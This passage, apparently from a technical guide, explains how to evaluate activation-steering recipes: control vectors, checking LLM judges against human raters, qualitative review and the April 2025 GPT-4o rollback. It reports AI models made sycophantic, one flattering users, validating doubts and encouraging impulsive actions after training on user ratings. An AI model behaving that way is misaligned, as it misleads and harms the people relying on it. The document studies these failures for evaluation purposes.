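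The table gives the average shifts for four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Each figure is a change in the gap between the log probabilities of two answers.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
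| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so held-out questions in that format can't show which is right. After the letters were reassigned, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letters, and in two cases they pushed away from the intended meaning.

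This doesn't always happen. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, one of the four models, Qwen, followed the meaning more than the letter. On a set of moral judgements, the four models on average did too, whichever way the researchers assigned the letters. Reassigning the letters is a practical way to check which one a model is following.

Averaging vectors built under all six assignments reduced the dependence on letters in every model. The gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters, but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the answer was the label word itself. A team that looked only at the original test would have rejected the better vector.

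The same researchers then tested written answers, using published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 chat models. Three LLM judges rated 918 responses from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The multiple-choice figures below are again changes in a log-probability gap, so only the signs are comparable across columns.

| Behaviour | Model | Multiple-choice change | Change in written answers |
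|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

Pooled over both models, Gao and colleagues report score changes on written answers of +1.60 for hallucination, +1.11 for sycophancy and −0.13 for refusal. The two hallucination figures in the table average 1.5, slightly below the pooled figure. Someone choosing by the multiple-choice results would promote the refusal vector, despite its lack of a clear effect on written answers, and drop the sycophancy vector, which clearly changed them. Weaker steering can't explain the refusal result on written answers, because that test used twice the strength of the multiple-choice test.

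Raj found a similar mismatch when he tested his frozen settings on written answers. He used 24 prompts per behaviour in each of the four models. A single LLM judge scored the behaviour from 0 to 4, and he didn't check its scores against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
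| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It lowered refusal as intended but didn't raise it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, so the setting meant to make the models more truthful seems, if anything, to have made them less truthful.

On 150 new TruthfulQA questions in the original two-option format, the hallucination settings had shifted the models' choices in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. One possible explanation for the written result is that a push in either direction disturbs the model's recall of facts, so it invents more. Raj didn't test this explanation, and a rise of 0.22 on fewer than 100 prompts per condition could also be partly noise.

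For a recipe that will affect written answers, then, multiple-choice scores are useful for narrowing down layers and strengths but shouldn't decide the winner.

### Answers that never finish

Some of Raj's steered responses didn't stop, so he reran any response that reached the 2,056-token limit with a limit of 4,096. Each prompt had three responses per model, one for each column of the table above. If any of the three still didn't finish, he removed all three before judging. This removed 12 of 288 sets, or about 4%.

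All 12 failures came from one model, Llama 3.1, in two conditions. Seven of 24 prompts (29%) failed when Raj steered it to refuse less, and five of 24 (21%) failed when he steered it to hallucinate more. A judged average can't include these failures. Raj reports the counts, so readers can see the problem, but a summary that gave only the averages would hide it.

Removing all three responses keeps the comparison paired, which is sensible for measuring a behaviour among answers that finish. It is the wrong rule for promotion, because users will send the removed prompts too. If 17 finished answers average 1.2 on the combined score and the other seven responses are endless loops that should score 0, including the loops lowers the average to 0.85. Removing the prompts also discards the unsteered model's good answers to them, which would have shown that steering caused the failure.

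The team should decide before the test how to score timeouts, empty outputs and judge replies that a program can't read. It should keep every failure caused by the recipe in the average and count failures separately for each group of prompts. If the judge caused the failure instead, it can rate the answer again.

### Random vectors and shuffled labels

Even a real improvement in the score may have little to do with the concept being steered. Pushing a model's activations in almost any direction disturbs the model. If the unsteered model usually agrees with users, a disturbed one may agree less often, and the score will show a drop in sycophancy.

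The simplest control replaces the steering vector with a random one of the same length and keeps the rest of the recipe the same. This should be repeated with several random vectors, because a single one might help or hurt by chance. Raj ran 20 for each of his 109 settings. On average, the random vectors had almost no effect, compared with a gain of 0.124 for the real ones. In 105 of the 109 settings, the real vector did better than at least 97.5% of the random vectors.

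A more demanding control uses the construction prompts but scrambles their labels. For each pair of prompts, a coin flip sets the order in which the two activations are subtracted. Averaging the differences gives a sign-randomised vector, which comes from the same data and procedure but lacks the consistent link to the behaviour. Raj's vectors beat at least 97.5% of these vectors in only 79 of the 109 settings.

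Luo and colleagues looked into why sign-randomised vectors are harder to beat. They took a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with three other kinds of vector, using 320 of each. They scaled each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, rather than giving the vectors equal lengths. The difference-of-means vector's average effect was 4.23.

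| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number that beat the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The purely random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, so a vector with no connection to sycophancy could produce about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Raj's random vectors had almost no effect, so the size of this effect varies and each team has to measure it for its own recipe.

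The real vector narrowly failed the test against sign-randomised vectors. Four of the 320 randomised vectors beat it, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to the real vector, so they were close copies of it.

The toy example from the first section shows how this happens. Pairing its prompts gives the differences (2, 0) and (4, 0), which average (3, 0). Giving each difference a random sign before averaging produces (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) or (−3, 0). After rescaling to length 3, half of these are identical to the real vector and half are its exact opposite, so shuffling the labels changes at most the sign.

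In general, let d_i be the difference for pair i and u the direction of the average difference, scaled to length 1. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between the sign-randomised and real vectors has a standard deviation of roughly

A = √(average of (d_i · u)²) / √(average of |d_i|²)

In the toy example A is 1, because every difference points along u. For the Qwen vector A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs won't necessarily help. Computing A takes only the stored activations, and a high value means the sign-randomised control will contain many near-copies.

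The audit shows that direction matters, because reversing the vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. But control vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect, so the audit doesn't show that this vector is special. That would be a serious objection to a claim about how the model represents sycophancy. It matters less for promotion, because a working recipe doesn't need to be unique. Failing to beat random vectors would be much more worrying, because the gain would then probably come from general disturbance or a flaw in the score.

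A control vector can't show whether the recipe produces a cruder behaviour that happens to score well. To check for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user states the fact correctly and one in which the user gets it wrong. They tested two models with two automated scores each. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is what a sycophancy test would normally measure. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right. Those recipes seem to have made the model contradict users more, whether or not they were mistaken.

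Most recipes can be tested with a similar pair of prompts. For the "be concise" recipe, one prompt could need a one-sentence answer and the other a full set of steps. The recipe should cut only the padding from each answer.

When three people rated the written answers in the same study, steering helped DeepSeek more than Qwen, the reverse of the automated result. Qwen had passed one of the two automated scores, but steering gave it only one more correct answer out of 64 when the user was wrong. DeepSeek had failed both scores, yet it gained 11 correct answers when the user was wrong and two when the user was right.

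## Checking the automated judge against human ratings

Luo and colleagues found that reversal only because they had people rate the written answers too. A team can't have people rate every output, but it can have them rate a sample and check how well their ratings agree with the LLM judge's.

The result of the check holds only for the judge, instructions and kind of output tested. For example, Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for AxBench concept ratings, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Evidence that people agree with one of these models is only weak evidence that they agree with the other.

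### Collecting the ratings

A sound check goes like this:

1. Sample outputs from every recipe under comparison, from the unsteered model, and from every score level that the judge gave.
2. Remove anything that identifies the recipe or shows the judge's score, and shuffle the outputs.
3. Give the raters the judge's own rubric and the same information that the judge had.
4. Start with a few items whose correct rating is obvious, and decide beforehand which mistakes disqualify a rater.
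5. Have at least two people rate each output without conferring.
6. Compare the people with each other, then compare the judge with the people.

Sampling from every score level matters because a random sample may contain few bad outputs. If 5% of answers are loops, 100 random answers will include about five, which is too few to show whether the judge catches them. Taking equal numbers from each level solves this, but the sample no longer has the same mix as the full set of outputs. If the judge fails 10% of all outputs but half of those in the sample, the team should weight each failed output by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each passed output by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when estimating a figure for all outputs.

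Hiding the recipe stops raters from knowing which candidate produced an answer, although anyone can still guess that a repetitive answer about gardening came from a steered model. It also helps to show each rater only one answer per prompt, so that they apply the rubric instead of comparing answers.

The number of outputs to rate depends on how precise the agreement rate has to be. If raters agree on 80% of 100 outputs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 30 outputs, it is about 14.

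The first check should use outputs from the selection prompts. The team may need to change the judge's instructions afterwards, and it should do that before anyone opens the held-out set.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of outputs that get the same rating from both raters. It can be high by luck, particularly when one rating is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

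κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this made-up example, a person and a judge each pass or fail 100 outputs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The person and the judge both pass 40 of the 100 outputs and both fail 30, so observed agreement is 0.7. The person passes 50% of the outputs and the judge passes 60%. If their ratings were independent, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the outputs and both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

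Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all outputs get the same rating. Suppose both raters pass 92 of 100 outputs, the person alone fails four others, and the judge alone fails the last four. They agree on 92%, but chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, so kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet's AC2, a measure designed to be less sensitive to such lopsided ratings, gives 0.91. Both figures are correct, because the raters agree on most outputs but not on any failures. If the judge is meant to catch failures, kappa is the more useful measure here.

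For graded scores, studies often report a correlation instead:

r = average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / (s_x × s_y)

where x and y are the two raters' scores for an output, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. The value runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version uses each score's rank in place of the score itself. Correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness. If a person rates four answers 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the judge rates them 0, 0, 1 and 1, the correlation is 1 although they never agree exactly.

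The judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other. If two careful people correlate at only 0.57, a judge that correlates with them at 0.58 does about as well as another person would. Both correlations have to be measured against the same kind of rating, either one person's or an average. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual quirks, so anyone agrees better with an average than with one person. If any two people correlate at 0.5, one person will correlate at about 0.61 with the average of three others. A judge that scores 0.61 against that average is therefore only as good as a single rater.

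### The human study of Contrastive Covariance Steering

The researchers who developed Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) ran an unusually careful human study to check the judge behind their results.

They excluded code, mathematics, punctuation and function words from the 50 concepts in their AxBench test, which left 35. They took ten of these, including fishing, dog training and islands, each with six instructions. The model answered each instruction five times, once unsteered and once with each of four steering methods (CCS, difference of means, PCA and Linear-AcT). The judge's software failed on four of the 300 answers, which left 296.

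Each of the 23 raters scored 17 or 18 answers in about half an hour. They didn't know which method had produced an answer, saw the answers in random order, and never saw two answers to the same instruction. Beforehand, each had to give a fluency score of 0 to a text that repeated one sentence three times, and a concept score of 0 to an answer that had nothing to do with its concept. The researchers had preregistered that they would exclude anyone who got either wrong.

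Each answer took three screens, always in the same order, and raters couldn't go back:

- The first screen showed only the answer, and asked for the fluency score.
- The second added the instruction, and asked for the instruction score.
- The third showed the answer with the concept, and asked for the concept score.

With this order, raters judge the English on the first screen, before they know what the model was supposed to mention. Someone who knew it was supposed to mention fishing might forgive an abrupt sentence about trout, or mark it down for being out of place. By the third screen, raters have seen the instruction, which the automated judge doesn't see when it scores the concept. The researchers accepted this difference so that people could give all three ratings after reading the answer once.

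They also told the human raters not to penalise lists and headings. They added that a concept could score 2 even if it didn't suit the instruction, because raters otherwise marked down the out-of-place mentions that steering is meant to produce. These clarifications are sensible, but the judge's instructions didn't include them, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The human raters and the automated judge ranked the five methods in the same order. Both gave CCS a combined score of 1.01. Linear-AcT came second, apparently with 0.50 from the human raters and 0.66 from the judge. In the human ratings, CCS beat each of the other methods on 58% to 67% of the instructions they shared.

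Its advantage came from the concept score, on which it matched or beat difference of means for 88% of instructions and the unsteered model for 97%. It did less well on the other two scores, matching or beating the unsteered model on fluency for 67% of instructions and on relevance for 59%.

The agreement on individual answers was weaker.

| Rating | Exact agreement between people | Gwet's AC2 between people | Spearman correlation, people and judge |
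|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| Relevance to the instruction | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

The figures for agreement between people come from only 94 of the 296 answers, because the other 202 had a single rater. They also use different measures from the last column, so the table can't show whether the judge agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. Calculating the same measure for both would have made that comparison possible.

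The judge scored fluency more strictly than people did, by 0.33 points on average. People gave 228 of the 296 answers the top score, while the judge gave 175 answers a 1. The paper attributes the low correlation to this difference in strictness and to so many human scores being at the top of the scale.

The crowding of scores at the top is the better explanation, because a uniform difference in strictness wouldn't lower a rank correlation at all. When 77% of answers share the top score, there are few differences in rank for the judge to match. But the same figures would also arise if people and the judge found fault with different answers. The paper doesn't report how the judge rated the 68 answers that people placed below 2, which would distinguish between these explanations.

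The raters may not have agreed much with each other about those answers either. If 77% of ratings were also 2s among the 94 answers, chance would produce at least 62% exact agreement. The observed 71.1% would then correspond to a kappa of only about 0.2, despite the AC2 of 0.780. For fluency, the study supports the judge's averages but offers little evidence that the judge can identify badly written answers. A sample with more damaged text would test this ability better.

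The judge and the human raters ranked the methods in the same order, which is reassuring, but a promotion decision is harder because the candidates can have closer scores. The study compared methods whose scores were far apart, with at most 60 answers each. If the paired differences have the variance of 0.64 assumed earlier, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 0.10. That is small enough to confirm a lead of about 0.5 over Linear-AcT, but too large to decide between two candidates that differ by 0.1.

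### Other checks of steering judges

Other studies have checked their judges on different tasks. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues) asked five people to rate steered outputs. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) steered answers about climate change towards values such as scientific accuracy or social justice. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) removed the part of a steering vector that makes a model easier to jailbreak, and used a judge to check that the model hadn't started refusing harmless requests.

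| Study | What the raters decided | Sample | People | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | AxBench ratings | 30 outputs each | 5 | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.58 |
| Pan and colleagues | Which of two answers emphasises a value more, or a tie | 240 pairs | 4, after excluding one | Kappa 0.41 | Kappa 0.51 |
| Li and Kasneci | Whether a response complies, refuses or does some of each | 250 responses | Apparently 1 | Not reported | 248 of 250 (99.2%) |

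With only 30 outputs, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.77, so the near-identical AxBench figures don't prove that the judge is as good as a human rater.

The kappa of 0.51 has two problems. It measures the judge's agreement with the majority view of up to four people, which is easier to match than one person's view. The researchers also excluded the fifth annotator because that person's labels barely correlated with those of the other annotators or the judge. The annotator may well have been careless, but removing people partly because they disagree with the judge will raise its agreement with whoever is left. The obvious-answer items in the CCS study are a fairer basis for exclusion because they don't depend on the judge's labels.

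The judge and human raters can also disagree about the result even when kappa is respectable. Pan and colleagues compared ordinary steering with a version that corrects for overlap between the steering vectors. The correction is meant to keep each vector from raising values other than its own, which they call spillover. The table shows how often raters chose the steered answer over the unsteered one.

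| Rater | Value in question | Ordinary steering | Corrected steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The intended value | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| Judge | Other values (spillover) | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| People | The intended value | 14.9% | 32.7% |
| People | Other values (spillover) | 11.5% | 13.6% |

In the judge's scores, 6.5 of the 8.1 points of improvement came from reduced spillover. The human ratings show no reduction in spillover, and the improvement there came from a stronger effect on the intended value. The paper presents the human ratings as confirmation that the correction works as claimed, which seems too generous.

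The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge's scores count a tie as half a win and the human ratings count it as no win. If people moved from calling ties to preferring the unsteered answer, spillover could have fallen without changing the human percentages. The human figures are also imprecise because the samples are small. They work out at 16 of 49 comparisons against 7 of 47 for the intended value, and 9 of 66 against 9 of 78 for spillover.

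A second LLM judge costs less than human raters but is less informative. When GPT-4o repeated the first judge's comparisons in that study, it reached almost the same overall result for corrected steering, even though kappa between the two judges on individual comparisons was only 0.39. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both models share but people don't.

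The judge's verdicts also depend on how its question is worded. When the judge compared the two kinds of steering directly on 50 questions, it preferred the corrected version on 20, 24 or 33 of them, depending on which of three phrasings the researchers used. A team should therefore freeze the judge's instructions along with the recipe, and repeat the human check if the instructions change.

### Clear-cut and graded labels

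The refusal judge matched the human labels far more often than the others, mainly because its task was easier. A model usually either answers a question or declines to. Answers emphasise social justice to varying degrees, and many pairs differ only slightly.

Raters can disagree more often on a scale with more points, even when their impressions are equally close. Suppose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one rater always places them half a point higher than another. With a single line between pass and fail, the two disagree about the 5% of outputs that fall just beside it. A three-point scale has two lines, so they disagree about 10%, and an 11-point scale has ten, so they disagree about half. Pass/fail disagreement is rarer still if most outputs are far from the line, as clear refusals and clear answers are.

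Both of the refusal judge's errors were borderline cases. In one, someone asked how to get a birth certificate for their neighbour Totoro, a cartoon character. The model declined and offered to help with information about a real person instead. The judge labelled this a partial refusal, while the human annotator labelled it a full one. Under the judge's instructions, a response that offers only alternatives is a full refusal, so the annotator was right.

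The 99.2% still calls for some caution, because false refusals are rare. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models studied, falsely refused 1.2% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a sample with so few refusals, a judge that labelled every response as compliance would be right almost 99% of the time. The 250 responses may have included more refusals, but the paper doesn't report how many. Li and Kasneci also report no human check of their other judge, which rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a response shows a behaviour such as power-seeking. That judge needed a check more, because rating the strength of a behaviour is harder than identifying a refusal.

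Where possible, it makes sense to ask the judge a question with a clear answer. For the "be concise" recipe, "Does the reply leave out a step the customer needs?" will probably produce better agreement with human ratings than a helpfulness score from 0 to 10. However, a yes-or-no question can't show a small improvement in an answer that was already acceptable.

### How judge errors create a false gain

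Even a judge that agrees well with people overall can favour one recipe. Suppose an old recipe and a new one both truly succeed on 20% of prompts, and the judge passes 90% of the successes from each. It also passes 15% of the old recipe's failures and 25% of the new one's. The new recipe's failures could pass more often if they are more fluent, or if they mention the concept without using it properly.

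Each recipe succeeds on 20 of 100 prompts, and the judge passes 18 of those 20 successes. It also passes 12 of the old recipe's 80 failures and 20 of the new recipe's 80. The new recipe's reported success rate is therefore 38%, eight percentage points above the old recipe's 30%, although the true rate is 20% for both.

In symbols, let T be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes and w the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The judge reports

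J = sT + w(1 − T)

and solving for T gives the correction:

T = (J − w) / (s − w)

This is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20 for the old recipe and (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20 for the new one, so the gain from 0.30 to 0.38 disappears.

The correction works only if the team measures s and w separately for each recipe. If it pools the human ratings and uses the average w of 0.20 for both, the corrected rates are (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 14% and (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 26%. The false gain grows from eight points to about 11, and the correction makes it look more trustworthy. For the same reason, a team can't take error rates from a published study or from last year's default.

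Measuring the rates requires many human ratings. If people identify 100 failures from each recipe, the uncertainty in w alone gives the corrected difference a margin of about 13 points either way, which is too wide to confirm or dismiss an eight-point gain. The formula also becomes unstable when s and w are close, and if they are equal, the judge's verdict contains no information about success.

For graded scores, a simpler correction is to subtract the judge's rating from the human rating for each output in the human-rated sample, then add the average difference to the judge's overall average. Suppose the judge's average across all the held-out prompts is 1.10 for the default and 1.30 for the candidate. On a random sample of outputs, people rate the default 0.05 lower than the judge does on average, and the candidate 0.15 lower. The corrected scores are 1.05 and 1.15, so the candidate's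 gain falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the sample isn't random, the team has to apply the weights described earlier before averaging the differences.

These ratings have to come from the final held-out outputs, after the keeper of the set has released them, because the judge may make different errors on the selection prompts. It is best to sample prompts and have people rate both recipes' answers to each one, so that the comparison stays paired. Both corrections treat the human ratings as the truth. That is a considerable simplification, since exact agreement is as low as 54.8% on the concept score. The main way to make it more reasonable is to have several people rate each output.

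## Reading the outputs before the decision

Raters check an output against existing written criteria. In a qualitative review, people read outputs to find faults that nobody has named yet.

The Eiffel Tower experiment shows what reading the outputs can reveal. The steered model sometimes claimed to be the tower and then took it back. The judge sometimes gave no credit for an answer that mentioned Paris or a large metal structure. The unsteered model scored much higher when instructed to mention the tower, but its mentions seemed perfunctory and not worked into its answers.

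### The reading procedure

1. Set aside a random sample of prompts for counting, and leave their outputs unread for now.
2. From the remaining prompts, draw some at random, some with the candidate's lowest scores, some with its highest, and some where the scores conflict.
3. For each prompt, show the old and new recipes' answers side by side, in random order, with no labels or scores.
4. Write free notes on anything that seems wrong in either answer.
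5. Reveal the scores and recipes, and group the notes into named faults. Define each fault clearly enough for someone else to recognise it.
6. Count each fault in both recipes' answers to the prompts set aside at the start, again without labels.

The low-scoring outputs show how the recipe fails, and some of the high-scoring ones may be worse than their scores suggest. Conflicting scores, such as a high rating from one judge and a low one from another, often point to a flaw in the scoring. The random draw is meant to catch faults that don't affect any score.

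Reading the answers in pairs helps the reviewer see what changed, even though raters do better with one answer at a time. A missing warning is easy to overlook unless the other answer includes it. The reviewer writes notes before seeing the scores because someone who has just seen full marks for fluency will probably look less hard for clumsy sentences.

Faults found in the first batch can't be reported as rates, because the batch contains more extreme outputs than a random sample would. Suppose 20 of 500 answers have a fault, and 10 of them are among the 12 lowest scores. A reviewer who reads those 12 and 48 ordinary answers will find the fault in at least 10 of 60, or 17%, even though the true rate is 4%.

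Even a purely random batch has this problem, because reviewers can name only the faults they see. A fault that affects 1% of answers has a 21% chance of appearing in 24 random ones. When it does appear, it affects at least one of the 24, and its apparent rate averages 4.7%. Counting the fault in fresh outputs removes this selection bias. The sample for counting has to be set aside before anyone takes out the best and worst outputs to read, because the remaining outputs are no longer typical.

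*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) gives an example of the grouping step. The researchers studied answers to people whose abusers use technology against them, for instance by installing spyware. They labeled the faults in each imperfect answer, such as a missing warning that a change may provoke the abuser. They then merged similar labels and dropped those that didn't recur, leaving 45 error patterns. Dropping one-off labels makes sense for describing common themes, but before a promotion, a serious fault in the fresh sample is worth counting even if it appeared only once.

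### Sixty pairs from the "be concise" recipe

Suppose the file-storage company's candidate has passed its test on 500 held-out prompts, and the keeper of the set releases the outputs. The company sets aside 200 of these prompts at random for counting. From the other 300 it draws 60 pairs: 24 at random, 12 with the candidate's lowest scores, 12 with its highest, and 12 where the candidate beat the default on the combined score but lost on the instruction score.

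Here are six of the (invented) notes. A and B are the two answers in their random order.

| Drawn from | Customer's request | Reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Get back a deleted folder | B doesn't mention that it's gone for good after 30 days. A does. |
| Highest scores | Cancel my plan | A is three tidy lines, but it never says that cancelling deletes the files. |
| Highest scores | Install the app on a second laptop | A says to sign in, but not where to get the app. |
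| Lowest scores | Explain this two-page invoice | B says there was an extra charge. Which one? |
| Conflicting scores | Furious about a double charge | B is correct but reads like a parking ticket. |
| Random | Change my card | A repeats the question, then offers further help twice. |

The first five complaints turn out to be about the candidate, and the last is about the default. The first two concern different topics, but both answers leave out information the customer could need to avoid losing files. The company therefore groups them under one fault, which is omitting a deadline or data loss that the relevant help page warns about. It groups the other complaints in the same way and counts each fault in the 200 pairs that nobody has read.

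| Fault | First 60 pairs, default | First 60 pairs, candidate | Fresh 200 pairs, default | Fresh 200 pairs, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a warning | 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Omits a step or detail the customer needs | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Is brusque with an upset customer | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pads the answer | 22 | 3 | 71 | 9 |

The candidate omitted a warning in 15% of the first batch but only 5.5% of the fresh sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. Seven of the 11 omissions were among the 20 or so questions about lost files, so roughly a third of the answers in that group lacked the warning.

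The pairing helps show whether the difference could be chance. Suppose both recipes omitted the warning on one prompt, leaving ten prompts on which only the candidate omitted it and one on which only the default did. If the recipes were equally prone to the fault, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 1.2% of the time. The differences in missing steps and brusqueness could easily be chance.

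The recipe clearly reduces the number of padded answers, from 71 to nine. None of the automated scores showed that answers were missing the warning, because a short, fluent, on-topic answer gets full marks with or without it.

The company can now turn the fault into an automated check. For each prompt that needs a warning, someone copies the warning from the help page, and the LLM judge checks whether the answer includes it in any wording. The company drafts the judge's instructions using the first 60 pairs, then tests them on the 400 answers in the fresh sample, which its reviewers have already labelled. Suppose the check catches 12 of the 13 omissions and wrongly flags six of the other 387 answers. With only 13 omissions, its true catch rate could be as low as two-thirds. The company can easily create more test cases by deleting the warning from good answers.

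If the company now lowers the steering strength to bring the warnings back, all 500 prompts become selection prompts and the changed recipe needs a new sealed set. It could have avoided this by reading the outputs for the selection prompts in the same way before it froze the recipe, which makes a surprise in the final reading much less likely.

### Criteria change as people read

People seem unable to list every fault in advance, though that would be simpler. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants marked sample outputs as good or bad, and the software used those marks to choose among possible checks.

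Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant said it was "hard to know until you see it", and another thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

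Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they suspect that more time wouldn't end it, because the criteria depend on the outputs. Their evidence is limited, since the participants spent at most 40 minutes on what was usually a supplied task. Later work has found similar changes elsewhere:

- *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a chatbot project in which experts made their criteria more descriptive during a first review of the rubric, mainly by clarifying the questions that the judge had to answer.
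- In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers examined a model's errors across a large collection of texts. They ended up tightening the rules for their human coders and correcting some of the human labels. The ambiguities behind those corrections are hard to notice in a small test set.

Some of these changes improve the criteria, but others may only bring them closer to whatever the model happens to write. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) looked at both kinds of change. Ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers) and ten lay users wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after reading three models' answers.

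People often added criteria because an answer was wrong or incomplete. One dietitian ruled out two kinds of diet after seeing an answer that recommended them. But they also turned features of the answers into requirements. When an answer opened by stating that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a rule that answers should say so right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting to the outputs. They didn't test whether the revised criteria were better, so their study can't answer this.

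A steering team risks letting the new recipe's answers influence the criteria used to judge them. After reading 40 very short answers, a reviewer may start to think that customers don't need the extra step. It makes sense to write some criteria before reading anything, as the experts in that study did in detail, and to record when and why each later one was added. If a definition changes halfway through, the reviewer has to recheck the earlier pairs. Anyone who relaxes a criterion written beforehand should have a reason that would have convinced them before they saw the candidate's answers.

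### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It is a well-documented case of a developer trusting the numbers over the people who read the outputs. OpenAI had changed the model by further training, not activation steering, but the decision to release it was much like a decision to promote a recipe.

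OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared the week after the release and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

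Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those for behaviour. Users in a small trial of the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it.

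OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease about the model, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

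OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and says that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. The company also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy evaluations, let some users opt in to test certain models early, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

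The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and user trials over its expert testers. That is fair, but the testers' description, "slightly off", also gave the decision-makers very little to go on, because it didn't identify the fault or how often it occurred. If someone had collected the testers' notes, named the fault and counted it in a few hundred random conversations, OpenAI could have weighed that figure against the user trial. It might still have launched the model, but it would have known much more about how the model behaved.

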